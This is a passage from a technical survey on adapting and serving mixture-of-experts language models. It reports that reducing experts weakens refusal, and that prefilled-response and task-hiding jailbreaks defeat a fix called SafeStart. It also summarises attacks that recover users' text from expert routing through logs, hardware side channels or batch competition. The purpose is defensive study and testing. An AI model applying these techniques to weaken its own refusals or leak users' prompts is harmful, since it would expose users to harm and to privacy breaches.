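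Harmful compliance also depends on how the number of experts is reduced. Top-p routing adds experts for each token until their combined weight reaches a threshold. With about the same number of experts on average, it raised Qwen1.5-MoE's harmful compliance by 30.1 points and reduced accuracy in mathematics more. Skipping experts whose weight falls below a set fraction of the top expert's weight caused no significant rise in harmful compliance. At the last token of the prompt, whose output determines how the answer begins, this rule kept more experts than the fixed cut did.

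### Smaller weights and a different first token

None of the three affected models rescales the weights of the selected experts. The two models added after the main analysis, DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, don't rescale either, and their compliance rose only when Potraghloo and colleagues removed more experts. Of the four models that rescale, only Qwen3-30B-A3B had a significant rise in compliance under the instruction not to refuse. The rise occurred when it ran two experts instead of eight, a setting at which its accuracy also collapsed.

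Dropping an expert without rescaling also reduces the total weight, so Potraghloo and colleagues tested the two changes separately. In the four-expert layer, running A alone at 0.70 would remove B but keep the total weight. Running A at 0.23 and B at 0.17 would keep both experts but reduce the total weight to 0.40, the same total as dropping B without rescaling.

Reducing the total weight was enough to raise harmful compliance in all three models. Removing experts while keeping the total weight the same raised it only in Qwen1.5-MoE. An operator might therefore avoid much of the problem in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by restoring the lost weight, but that wouldn't be enough for Qwen1.5-MoE.

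The damage happens early in the answer. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE responses that reducing the experts turned from safe to harmful, 92 differed from the original model's response at the first token. Potraghloo and colleagues also reduced the experts only for the prompt and that first token, then let the original model continue. This reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful responses in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE.

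They traced this to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. Reduction moved the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt along this direction, toward where harmless requests lie. Moving it back removed 97% of the first-token increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while moving it in random directions did not reduce it. Applying the same shift to the original models reproduced 100% and 75% of the increase, respectively. This is good causal evidence for those two models, but in DeepSeek-MoE-16B the first token did not account for the increase.

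### Running all experts at the start

SafeStart, a remedy based on this timing, runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to fewer. When the models were instructed not to refuse, harmful compliance changed by −0.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, +1.3 in OLMoE and +0.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Potraghloo and colleagues then fixed their settings and tested the method on 889 requests they hadn't used to design it. The figures are percentage-point changes from the original model.

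| Model | Fewer experts throughout | SafeStart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 | +0.6 |
| OLMoE | +10.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 | +2.6 |

At the chosen confidence level, the results ruled out a rise of more than 3 points over the original for Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE, but not for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where SafeStart removed only 56% of the increase. Protecting eight tokens removed 90% of the combined increase in the three models, compared with 81% for protecting one.

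SafeStart also helped with methods that vary the number of experts by layer or by token. One of these, LExI, raised OLMoE's harmful compliance from 15.6% to 46.4% on another set of requests, and adding SafeStart lowered it to 18.5%.

With the server handling eight requests at once, keeping two thirds of the experts made generation 15% to 28% faster on the six models timed. SafeStart kept at least 85% of that gain, and the wait for the first token stayed within 1% of the original model's. With about half the experts kept, generation with SafeStart was 38% to 44% faster than with the original model, and SafeStart still removed at least 86% of the increase in harmful compliance.

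Short answers gain less because the eight protected tokens make up a larger share of them, 20% of a 40-token answer compared with 3% of a 256-token one. Expert reduction also helps little on a busy server. If Qwen1.5-MoE's router picked among its 60 experts at random, a batch of eight tokens would use about 42% of them with k = 4 and 34% with k = 3. A batch of 128 tokens would use more than 99% either way, so the GPU would read nearly all of them. In the measurements, expert reduction at that batch size made four of the six models at most 5% faster. SafeStart can therefore return to the full number of experts when the batch is large.

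### Where SafeStart fails

A jailbreak can push the decision to comply past the tokens SafeStart protects. When the prompt dictated the opening words of the response, Ling-lite's harmful compliance rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 points without it. When the prompt hid the harmful request among unrelated tasks, Qwen1.5-MoE's rate rose by 5.1 points with SafeStart and barely changed with expert reduction alone. Potraghloo and colleagues didn't test prompts designed to defeat SafeStart.

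The SafeStart software handles only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt, and a server usually reuses the results it stored while writing them. SafeStart would have computed most of those results with fewer experts, so the server would have to track which ones and recompute them with all the experts before continuing. The software also doesn't support MoE models with quantized experts, which many people use on their own computers.

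Finally, SafeStart can't restore deleted experts, and its results don't show how deletion affects refusal. Deletion doesn't necessarily reduce the total weight. If pruning removes B and its row in the router from the four-expert layer, the scores of the remaining experts become 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Without further rescaling, A and C have a total weight of 0.86, up from the original 0.70. The shift that weakened refusal in the SafeStart experiments may therefore not occur after deletion, or may take a different form.

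### Compression without the owner's permission

Pruning lets a device owner run a large model, but it can also harm the company that built the model. *Exploiting the Experts* (Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi et al., 2025) considers someone who has access to a model's weights but no permission to make a specialized copy. That person keeps the experts most active on one task and fine-tunes them, bypassing the licence to get a cheaper model for that task.

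Pruning alone lowered accuracy on a set of language classification tasks. Mixtral-8x7B scored 86.1% with all eight experts per layer, 83.7% with four and 78.9% with two. The larger Mixtral-8x22B fell from 88.5% to 86.2% and 81.0%. Mixtral runs two experts per token, so when only two are left in a layer, every token goes through both. These scores may overstate the pruned copy's ability, because guessing would already get between a third and half of the answers right. They are also weak evidence of whether the copy can write well.

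One proposed defence is to train the experts to share knowledge, so that deleting any of them removes something the task needs. This would also make legitimate pruning harder. Guha Neogi and colleagues also suggest limiting fine-tuning to services the owner controls. That can protect a hosted model, but it can't stop someone who has already downloaded the weights from fine-tuning them.

### Choosing between deletion, reduction and a smaller model

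If the full model fits in memory and the aim is speed, running fewer experts is better than deleting them because the operator can reverse the change immediately. SafeStart is worth adding, particularly for models that don't rescale their weights. On a server that usually handles a hundred or more requests at once, running all the experts is simpler and only slightly slower.

If the model doesn't fit in memory, running fewer experts won't help. Quantizing Qwen3-30B-A3B to 8 bits would shrink it to about 29 GiB, close to what deleting half its experts achieves. Szentmiklossy and colleagues' results support trying quantization first. If the model is still too large, a smaller one from the same developer has the advantage that it was safety-trained with all its weights present. That doesn't guarantee better refusal, and none of these studies compared a pruned model with a smaller one on safety.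 Deleting a quarter of the experts is most defensible when the tasks are narrow and the smaller model does them badly.

As with pruning individual weights, deleting different experts for each user makes more sense on a person's own device than on a shared server, but there is almost no direct evidence about its safety. The Hostinger experiments used a company's traffic and didn't measure refusal, and Szentmiklossy and colleagues varied the safety data but not the user. An owner who tries it should calibrate on the same kind of data mixture as for weight pruning, start by removing a small share of the experts, and keep the full model on disk in case the pruned one stops refusing harmful requests.

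## Serving many users without leaking their text

On a shared server, the operator's staff, other customers and the hardware's owner may be able to observe traces of a user's conversation. In an MoE model, those traces can include the routing, which can reveal most of the text.

### Why routing reveals text

A router that selects 8 of 128 experts can pick any of about 1.4 trillion sets. Identifying one set takes about 40 bits, compared with about 17 for one token in a vocabulary of 150,000. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes such a selection in each of its 48 layers, so its routing could in theory carry more than 1,900 bits per token.

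The real figure is lower than that ceiling because routers use some sets much more than others and different layers partly repeat the same information. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) estimated it for GPT-OSS-20B, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. The ceiling for that model is 363 bits per token. Counting how often each set occurred in real text gave at most 206 bits. Identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes 17.6 bits.

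To find out how much text an attacker could recover, researchers ran 100 million tokens of public web text through the model and recorded which experts it selected. They trained a decoder on these pairs of text and routing, then gave it only the routing of new 32-token passages. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens, or about 29 out of 32. A simpler decoder that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%, so using the surrounding tokens helped considerably. The average doesn't show how well the decoder recovers names or passwords, which may be the tokens that matter most.

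The attacker in this experiment doesn't need the router's weights or scores, but does need a complete record of the experts selected for each token. Training the decoder also requires known text and its routing from the same kind of model, which anyone can produce if the model is public. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test whether a decoder trained on one model works on another or how much text it recovers when the record is missing some layers, and they didn't systematically test longer passages. A personal adapter changes the routing somewhat, so a decoder trained on the base model might do worse on an adapted one.

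Replacing some of the recorded selections with random experts, to imitate an attacker with imperfect measurements, lowered the decoder's accuracy but did not stop the reconstruction. The test altered only the record, so it doesn't show how much worse the model's answers would be if an operator randomized the routing itself.

Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting routing data as carefully as text. An operator who deletes conversations but keeps routing logs for each token may still be able to recover most of the text. Totals over many users' requests are enough to monitor the load on each expert.

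### Inferring the routing from hardware

An attacker without access to the logs may still be able to infer the routing from the hardware. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated four side channels on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using an AMD Ryzen Threadripper Pro processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU.

| Hardware | What the attacker observed | What it revealed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Competition for the processor's caches | How many prompt tokens each expert processed | Correlation of 0.901 with the true counts |
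| CPU | Whether an expert's memory had just been in use | Which experts ran for each generated token | 99.2% |
| GPU | Number of threads, from performance counters | How many prompt tokens each expert processed | Correlation of 0.993 with the true counts |
| GPU | How quickly the GPU located an expert's memory | Which experts ran for each generated token | 94.3% |

The side channels reveal less about prompts than about answers. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so the attacker observes only a total for each expert. The model generates the answer one token at a time, so the attacker can observe which experts each token uses. The reconstruction by Nuriyev and Kulp used the set of experts for each prompt token, so an attacker who has only MoEcho's totals couldn't repeat it.

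The totals can still reveal sensitive facts. Ding and colleagues generated health-related prompts that each mentioned one of 116 illnesses, and trained a classifier to identify the illness from the totals. When the prompts followed a fixed form that the attacker knew, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time, whether the attacker obtained the totals through the CPU or the GPU. It was less accurate on free text, which is closer to what people type into a chatbot. Even with totals recorded directly by software, it identified the illness in 56.5% of short free-text prompts and 68.8% of long ones, compared with 0.9% by guessing.

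Qwen1.5-MoE leaked more, at 74.4% and 94.5%. A small model with four experts per layer leaked far less, at under 10%. This fits the idea that many specialized experts reveal more than a few general ones, although the small model differs in other ways too.

The attack recovered 92.8% of the tokens in answers through the CPU and 82.5% through the GPU, compared with 93.6% from a direct record. These answers were probably easier to decode than the web text, because a model had written them and they used fewer than 40,000 different tokens. Training the decoder on text about the wrong subject lowered its accuracy to between 68% and 86%. Training it on three subjects restored accuracy to above 91%, so an attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the user will discuss.

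### What an attacker would need in a real service

Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use any of these channels. The attacker has to run a program on the same physical machine, and for the cache channel, on the same processor core. The two channels that identify experts for each generated token also require the attacker and the user to share a copy of the model in memory, and the attacker must take measurements as fast as the model generates tokens. Reading the thread counts requires access to the GPU's performance counters.

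Ding and colleagues consider attacks by another customer renting part of the same server and by malware on the user's own computer. The rented server is the more worrying case because malware would often have simpler ways to read the text.

Other activity on the machine makes the attack harder. With three other users running the same model, the accuracy of identifying experts fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. Adding a fourth user did not reduce accuracy further, because the hardware could run only three such processes at once.

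Those users ran separate processes. Most large services instead combine many requests in one batch, so an observer would see the experts used for the whole batch. A large batch uses nearly all the experts in a layer, so knowing which ones ran would reveal little about any one user. A count of tokens per expert would reveal more. This is an inference, since Ding and colleagues didn't attack a batched server.

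Some attackers wouldn't need a side channel. In distributed inference, different people's machines each run part of a model, so a malicious host can record the routing directly, as Nuriyev and Kulp point out. In a data centre that puts each expert on its own GPU, seeing which GPUs are busy might be enough. Nuriyev and Kulp describe these attacks as possible but didn't test them, and MoEcho's experiments covered only single devices.

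### Whether adaptation would reveal who is writing

None of these experiments used personal adapters or experts. Luo and colleagues support their warning about routing as a side channel by citing MoEcho, which inferred what the input contained but didn't identify who wrote it.

That can come close to revealing identity when the input describes a person. From short free-text prompts, the classifier correctly inferred the stated gender 81.1% of the time and the stated age group, one of eight, 45.6% of the time. Ding and colleagues also gave photographs of 300 celebrities to DeepSeek-VL2, a model that processes images as well as text. The first guess at the celebrity's identity, based on the totals for each expert, was correct in 25.0% of cases, compared with 0.3% by chance. In both tests, though, the prompt or picture itself contained the information.

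Designs that assign users to experts could leak identity more directly. If a router sends each user's text to one of four experts, each serving a group of users, anyone who observes which expert runs learns the user's group. That is at most 2 bits of information, and singling out one person among a million takes about 20, so the group alone wouldn't identify anybody. It could still be sensitive if the groups correspond to something like a language or a medical condition. In a design like P-React, where every expert runs for every user, an observer would learn nothing about the chosen personality from which experts ran.

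A personal adapter may be more revealing because only one person uses it. Someone who detected that the server had just read a particular adapter from memory would know that its owner was active, even without learning what they wrote. MoEcho's memory channels might make this possible, but Ding and colleagues tested those channels on experts, which are much larger than most adapters.

Personalizing through the prompt can also leak information about users. A token's routing depends on the text up to that point, so a profile at the start of every request would produce nearly the same routing each time. An observer could use this repetition to link requests from the same person without decoding them. A server that caches its results for the profile avoids recomputing them, but caches can leak too. Ding and colleagues cite two attacks that infer private prompts from the timing of caches shared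 between users, and neither attack requires a model with experts.

To test directly whether an adapter identifies its owner, one could run the same prompts through many users' adapters and train a classifier to tell the adapters apart by their routing. Because the prompts would be identical, any accuracy above chance would have to come from differences between the adapters.

### How requests in the same batch affect one another

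Users with no access to the hardware may still affect one another if the server processes their requests together. This hardly happens in a dense model, which computes each request in a batch independently. But some MoE systems limit how many tokens an expert can process per batch, so one user's tokens can take up capacity that another user's tokens need. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Hayes and colleagues (2024), who showed that an attacker could fill the experts another user's text needed. Those experts then left some of that user's tokens unprocessed, and the model's answers got worse.

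Yona and colleagues used the same competition to steal text. Their attack needs expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens with the highest scores from the whole batch instead of each token being matched with its best experts. The number of tokens per expert is

K = B · L · γ / N

where B is the number of sequences in the batch, L is their length, γ is the average number of experts per token and N is the number of experts. With 32 sequences of 40 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert processes 160 tokens.

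The attack exploits ties for the last of these places. If the attacker correctly guesses the next character of the victim's message, the guess and the real character get equal scores, and their order in the batch determines which one the expert processes. Swapping the order therefore changes the attacker's output when the guess is right, but not when it is wrong.

In the experiment, the attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words in full, with an average of up to 100 queries to the target model per character. But the conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral-8x7B, replaced its normal routing with expert choice, rounded some values so that ties would occur, and limited guesses to lowercase letters and spaces. The attacker also needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and a way to have the victim's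 message processed repeatedly.

The attack doesn't scale well either. To interpret the outputs, the attacker has to consider up to 2^(DN) combinations of experts for a model with D layers and N experts per layer, which is 65,536 for the two layers tested and 2^256 for all 32 layers of Mixtral. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems, though they expect that others could improve it.

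The 2024 attack requires expert-choice routing, which most current models don't use. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) describes selecting experts for each input as the mainstream approach and expert choice as an alternative. All nine models that Potraghloo and colleagues studied select a fixed number of experts per token. The attack is therefore mainly of historical interest, but an operator should still check whether the serving software limits the number of tokens per expert, because such a limit can make users compete for experts under other kinds of routing too.

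Newer methods that share experts across a batch could bring the dependence back. Potraghloo and colleagues cite four, one from 2024 and three from 2026. These methods either steer tokens toward experts already in use or cap the number of different experts the batch uses.

Suppose the attacker's token would normally go to A and B in the four-expert layer, with weights of 0.40 and 0.30. A outputs 2.0, B outputs −1.0 and C outputs 1.0, so the layer produces 0.50 if the weights aren't rescaled. If another user's token already needs C and the server redirects the attacker's token from B to C, whose weight is 0.20, the layer produces 1.00. The attacker's answer might then change depending on the other user's text, even though B and C aren't tied.

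It is unclear whether anyone could recover text this way. In a large batch, many people's tokens would influence the choice, and the attacker wouldn't know whose tokens caused a change. None of the leakage experiments above tested a method of this kind. Until someone does, an operator who wants more speed could reduce the number of experts separately for each token, which doesn't redirect one user's tokens because of another's, and use SafeStart to protect refusal.

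### Encrypted inference

In all these attacks, the user trusts the operator with the text. Encrypted inference removes the need for that trust by letting the operator run the model without reading the prompt.

One building block is secret sharing. The system splits each number into two parts, for example 7 into 52 and −45, and gives one part to the user's device and the other to the server. Real systems choose the parts so that neither reveals anything about the number by itself. Another building block is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

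Encrypting the text doesn't fully protect it in an MoE model, because the operator could still observe which experts' weights the computation uses. Running every expert on every token would hide this, but Qwen1.5-MoE selects only 4 of 60 experts, so it would need 15 times as much expert computation.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, select the expert under encryption instead. If a token needs expert B out of four, the system represents the choice as the list (0, 1, 0, 0) and encrypts it. The server multiplies each expert's weights by the matching entry and adds the results:

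0 · A + 1 · B + 0 · C + 0 · D = B

It performs the same steps whichever expert the token needs and ends up with an encrypted copy of B's weights. It then runs only that expert.

This kept accuracy on three language tests within 0.1 points of the scores without encryption, but it is extremely slow. With a model of 7 billion weights and 128 experts per layer, eight tokens took 12.1 minutes on a fast local network and 14.7 minutes on a slower connection. The two machines exchanged 2.9 gigabytes. BumbleBee, an earlier system that ran all the experts, needed 32.3 minutes and 19.1 gigabytes. The experiments used one expert per token, whereas Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight, and the researchers couldn't test more than 128 experts because they ran out of memory.

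Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoMoE*, hide the routing by giving every expert the same number of tokens,

t = mk / n

where m is the number of tokens, k is the number of experts per token and n is the number of experts. For a prompt of 128 tokens and a router that selects 6 of 64 experts, t is 12. If 20 tokens select an expert, it processes the 12 with the highest router weights and skips the other eight. If only five select it, the system adds seven dummy tokens. The total work is about the same as in the ordinary model.

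Skipping tokens without regard to their weights reduced accuracy by up to 7%. Keeping the tokens with the highest weights restored average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks to 99.2% of the original. CryptoMoE was 2.8 to 3.5 times faster than an encrypted system that ran all the experts, and reduced communication by a factor of 2.9 to 4.3. Zhou and colleagues tested it on DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, which are closer to the models people use than those in the SecMoE experiments.

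The speedup may not extend to writing long answers. With a single new token, the formula gives t = 6/64, but an expert can't process a fraction of a token. If every expert has to process at least one token, the system must run all the experts again.

A skipped token loses an expert it would normally use, which could also weaken refusal, as expert reduction did in some models. The eight reasoning tasks wouldn't reveal such a change, so anyone who adopts CryptoMoE should test refusal separately.

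Both systems protect the text only if the user and the operator follow the protocol, though either may try to learn more from what they receive. The operator probably still learns the prompt's length.

### Keeping the router and personal parts on the device

An approach that needs fewer resources is to keep the most personal parts of the model on the user's device. PFL-MoE and pFedMoE are federated designs in which each device has its own expert and router. The router combines the personal expert with a part that all users share, and the device sends only the shared part's updates to the server. This hides the personal expert and its routing from the operator. Both designs come from research on image classification, so they offer little evidence about chatbots.

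Attackers can also sometimes reconstruct training examples from the updates. *PC-MoE* (2025) tries to limit this leakage by dividing the experts among the participants. Each token's update involves only a few experts, so any one participant receives only a small part of the update. The method protects training data but not the text that people send while using the model.

Summaries of private data may also reveal private information. In *MetaMoE* (2026), each participant sends the server expert weights and an average of internal vectors computed partly from private data, which the server uses to set up the shared router. The paper claims that these averages contain negligible private information. That is plausible for an average over thousands of examples, but in an average over ten, each example accounts for a tenth of the result, so a user with little data would need a stronger guarantee.

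Keeping the router on the device doesn't hide the routing if the experts are on a server, since the device has to send the server its choice of experts. *CipherGenome* (2026) addresses this case for a genome model with 15.1 billion weights. Its protocol sends the experts' calculations to outside servers in encrypted form and assumes that all the servers may collude against the user. An attack that reconstructed the input from unencrypted calculations did no better than chance on encrypted ones. To hide the choice of experts, the device also adds dummy work in each layer, which reduced the routing leak to near chance. The result is encouraging, but DNA sequences differ considerably from conversations, so adding dummy work might protect a chatbot less well or require more computation.

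### Noise, fixed patterns and separate batches

Operators who handle the text unencrypted can still hide it from other customers. Ding and colleagues suggest training the router with random noise, and Nuriyev and Kulp suggest adding noise to its scores or regularly renumbering the experts. Neither group measured the effect on the model's answers. Random routing could send a harmful request to experts that make the model more likely to comply, so noise strong enough to protect privacy might make the model refuse less often. Renumbering avoids this because the same experts still run, but an attacker who observes enough text after each change could learn the new numbers from how often each expert runs.

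Fixed-pattern execution makes the server do the same visible work whatever the text. The simplest version runs every expert on every token and discards the outputs that the router didn't select. This wouldn't change the answers, but it would multiply the experts' computation by 8 in GPT-OSS-20B and by 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Giving each expert a fixed number of tokens, as CryptoMoE does, takes less computation. If a batch mixed several users' text, the operator would have to set that number separately for each user, or users would again compete for places in each expert.

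Separating users' batches prevents one person's request from changing another's answer. Yona and colleagues call keeping requests independent a crucial first step, but they didn't measure its overhead. A rough calculation suggests that fully separate batches would require many more memory reads. If 128 users each need one token from Qwen1.5-MoE, the GPU has to read 4 experts per layer for each user when it serves them separately, or 512 expert reads per layer. Serving them together takes at most 60, because the GPU reads each expert no more than once.

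A server can keep requests independent more efficiently by processing them in the same batch but selecting experts for each token without considering the others. Models with ordinary per-token routing already do this, as long as the server doesn't limit the number of tokens per expert or redirect tokens to experts that other requests use.

The table compares the defences. Where nobody has measured the cost, it gives the calculated one or leaves it open.

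| Defence | What it hides, and from whom | Cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecMoE | Text and routing, from the operator | 12 to 15 minutes for eight tokens | Probably the prompt's length; more if either side breaks the protocol |
| CryptoMoE | Text and routing, from the operator | About 0.8% of accuracy, plus the cost of encryption | The same as for SecMoE |
| PFL-MoE, pFedMoE | The personal expert and its routing, from the operator | Not measured for chatbots | Information in the shared updates |
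| Noise in the routing | Part of the routing, from an observer | Not measured; may affect answers and refusal | Enough routing to recover some text |
| Running every expert | Which experts the router selected, from other customers | 8 to 16 times the experts' work (calculated) | Text and router scores, to the operator |
| Separate batches | One user's influence on another's answers | Not measured; many more weights to read | Hardware traces, and text to the operator |

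An ordinary chat service can sensibly start by not logging routing for each token, blocking customers' access to performance counters, and avoiding methods that let one request affect which experts another uses. These steps have few drawbacks. Customers with particularly sensitive text should have a machine to themselves, which removes the other tenants that MoEcho's cloud attack depends on. Someone who doesn't trust the operator at all would do better to run a smaller model at home, because encrypted inference is still too slow for conversation.

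## Testing the adapted model before release and after each change

The operator of an adapted model needs to know whether it still refuses what the original refused. The most direct way to check is to send both models the same requests and compare each pair of answers. Potraghloo and colleagues did this for models running fewer experts, and the method can be used for any other change to a model.

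### What to send to both models

Both models should run exactly as users will get them, with the same server software, system message, chat format and sampling settings. Only the changes under test should differ. Approximating the real setup can give misleading results. When Potraghloo and colleagues imitated SafeStart by switching models partway through each answer, OLMoE's harmful compliance was 3.4 points above the original's, compared with 1.3 points when SafeStart ran in the server itself.

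The test needs several kinds of request:

- Plain harmful requests, and the same requests inside several different jailbreaks. Running four experts instead of six raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's harmful compliance by 3.4 points on plain requests and by 13.1 under a role-play jailbreak.
- Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts, contains both kinds.
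- Ordinary tasks, including the one for which the operator adapted the model.

Results on harmful and harmless prompts should be read together. With three experts instead of four, Qwen1.5-MoE refused 18.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts instead of 24.0%, but it also answered many more harmful requests, so the lower refusal rate is misleading on its own.

The operator should also run the original model several times, with the requests in a different order each time. A GPU that processes requests in batches doesn't give exactly the same results on every run, so some answers change even when the model hasn't.

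### Comparing the answers pair by pair

The clearest published example is Qwen1.5-MoE run with three experts per token instead of four, under the jailbreak that tells it not to refuse. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers that the three-expert and four-expert versions gave to 472 requests.

| | Harmful with three experts | Safe with three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in the original | 206 | 14 |
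| Safe in the original | 101 | 151 |

The original gave 220 harmful answers (46.6%) and the changed model gave 307 (65.0%). The net rise is (101 − 14)/472, or 18.4 points.

The exact McNemar test shows whether chance could explain such a rise. It ignores the 357 requests whose label stayed the same. If the change had no systematic effect, each of the other 115 would be equally likely to turn harmful or safe, like a coin toss. The test therefore computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as 101 to 14:

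p = 2 · Σ C(115, i) / 2¹¹⁵, summed over i from 0 to 14

C(115, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of 115, and the factor of 2 covers uneven splits in either direction. The result is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so chance is not a credible explanation.

When OLMoE ran six experts instead of eight on plain requests, three answers turned harmful and six turned safe. If a changed answer were equally likely to go either way, three or fewer of the nine would turn harmful in 130 of 512 cases. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2 · 130/512, or 0.51, so these changes are no evidence of an effect.

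Pairing the two models' answers to each request makes the test more sensitive because the requests are equally difficult for both. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 63 answers turned harmful and 32 turned safe under the same jailbreak as in the first example, which gives p = 0.002. An unpaired test would give about 0.04. Pairing also helps when the server picks tokens at random. In three such runs, the original Qwen1.5-MoE's harmful compliance was 53.8%, 49.6% and 39.0%, but the rise from removing an expert stayed between 16.5 and 17.6 percentage points.

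A model's behavior can change even if its total number of harmful answers doesn't. When researchers removed an expert from Qwen1.5-MoE, 14 of its answers to plain requests turned harmful and 14 turned safe. Only nine labels changed when they reran the original model, so removing the expert had evidently altered which requests the model answered. An operator should read the newly harmful answers even if the total hasn't risen, because they may be more dangerous than the ones that disappeared.

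The reruns also reduce the risk of judging a change against an unusual baseline run. The first run of the original DeepSeek-MoE-16B gave more harmful answers under the jailbreak than any of its four reruns. Using four experts instead of six appeared to lower harmful compliance by 0.6 points compared with that first run, but raised it by 1.2 points compared with the average of all five runs.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the model is safe, especially in a small test. If five of 50 answers turn harmful and none turns safe, the rate of harmful answers rises by ten percentage points, but p is 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It is better to set the largest acceptable rise in advance and release the model only if the confidence interval lies below it. Potraghloo and colleagues set this limit at three percentage points.

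### Why the judge changes the size of the effect

The human annotators' lower figure for the Qwen1.5-MoE example, 13.6 points, counts only clearly harmful answers. It rises to 17.0 points with partial answers included, which go along with the request but are too vague, general or short to be useful. Llama Guard 3 labelled at least 89% of partial answers as harmful, which explains most of the gap.

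Suppose a change turns 10 refusals out of 100 into detailed instructions and another 5 into vague attempts. A strict judge finds a rise of 10 points and a lenient one finds 15. If another change turns detailed instructions into vague attempts, the strict judge finds an improvement and the lenient one finds no change. Strict labels better reflect the harm an answer could do, while lenient ones show earlier that refusal is weakening. The operator should decide which to use before looking at the results.

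A second automated judge is useful because two judges can disagree even about whether harmful answers became more or less common. When the jailbreak hid the harmful request among unrelated tasks, the rate of harmful answers from Qwen1.5-MoE changed by −0.2 points according to Llama Guard 3 and by +7.8 points according to a classifier from the HarmBench test set. The gap was larger when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran two experts instead of eight. On plain requests, its rate rose by 30.3 points according to Llama Guard 3 and by 1.5 points according to the HarmBench classifier. Of the 147 answers that Llama Guard 3 newly labelled as harmful, 67 were mostly repeated phrases.

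Incoherent answers need their own label. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, separates coherent refusals, incoherent output and coherent harmful answers.

People should then read the pairs whose label changed under either judge, plus a random sample of the rest, because an automated judge can be wrong about both answers in a pair. The readers shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. Potraghloo and colleagues also put the two answers to each request in different sessions. In 97.3% of cases, their two annotators agreed on whether an answer was harmful.

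### Testing thousands of adapters

One such test takes little compute. Potraghloo and colleagues ran five versions of a model on 1,416 prompts each. On one GPU, generating the responses took 12 to 24 minutes and judging them took 17 to 24. Testing becomes difficult when every user has a different model.

If an adapter answers none of n harmful requests, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

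p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the model refuses all n test requests, the upper bound on its compliance rate is the rate at which n refusals in a row would happen only 5% of the time. The bound is 5.8% for 50 requests and 1.0% for 300. It applies only to requests like those in the test, so it does not cover a jailbreak that the tester left out.

At the speed above, 300 requests for each of 10,000 users would take roughly 200 to 340 GPU hours, plus the time needed to switch between adapters. That is practical once, but not every night. Nobody could read a useful sample of the three million answers, either.

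Testing a random sample of users' adapters takes less time, but it leaves individuals unprotected. If the operator thoroughly tests 300 of the 10,000 adapters and finds no bad ones, up to about 1% (100 people's models) could still be bad, and the test doesn't identify which.

A short screen of every adapter finds the worst ones more efficiently. In the earlier example, 9,900 adapters answer 2% of harmful requests and 100 answer 70%. The operator could send each adapter 20 harmful requests and set aside any that answers four or more for the full test. The screen would take 14 to 23 GPU hours, catch practically all of the 100, and raise about six false alarms. But it would often miss moderate damage, because an adapter that answers 10% of harmful requests would reach four answers only 13% of the time.

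Grouping similar adapters helps find moderate damage. An operator could group them by language, kind of training data and training settings, or by the weight changes themselves. For LoRA, the comparison should use the product BA, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the model unchanged. Sending 20 requests to each of 15 similar adapters gives 300 answers for the group, but these estimate only the group's average, so one bad adapter among 14 good ones can go unnoticed. Testing the least typical adapters more thoroughly reduces that risk.

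It also makes sense to start testing with the adapters that change the model most. That change can be measured by the size of BA relative to the original weights or by routing drift on harmful requests. The change in the model's first-token probabilities is probably more informative and requires no full answers, since the first token often settles whether a model refuses. None of these measures can replace a refusal test. Two adapters of the same size can differ greatly if only one moves the weights in the danger direction that Wang and colleagues computed.

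Testing should therefore include some adapters chosen at random. Only these give a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, because the others were chosen for looking suspicious. Running many tests also produces false alarms. If 10,000 harmless adapters are each tested at a significance threshold of 0.05, up to 500 will fail by chance on average. Repeating the test on new requests would clear most of them.

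### When the safe answer depends on the user

All these tests assume that a request is equally harmful whoever sends it. Luo and colleagues criticize that assumption in their June 2026 survey and cite two benchmarks that avoid it but measure quite different things.

The 43.2% figure comes from *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, PENGUIN, contains 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, money and relationships. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each scenario pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with up to ten facts about the person, such as age, emotional state and history of self-harm.

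Six models answered each question with and without these facts. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for attention to risk, empathy and fit with the person's situation, and the score is the average of the three ratings. It rose from 2.8 to 4.0 when the models had the facts. The 43.2% is the relative increase in this score, not in the number of safe answers.

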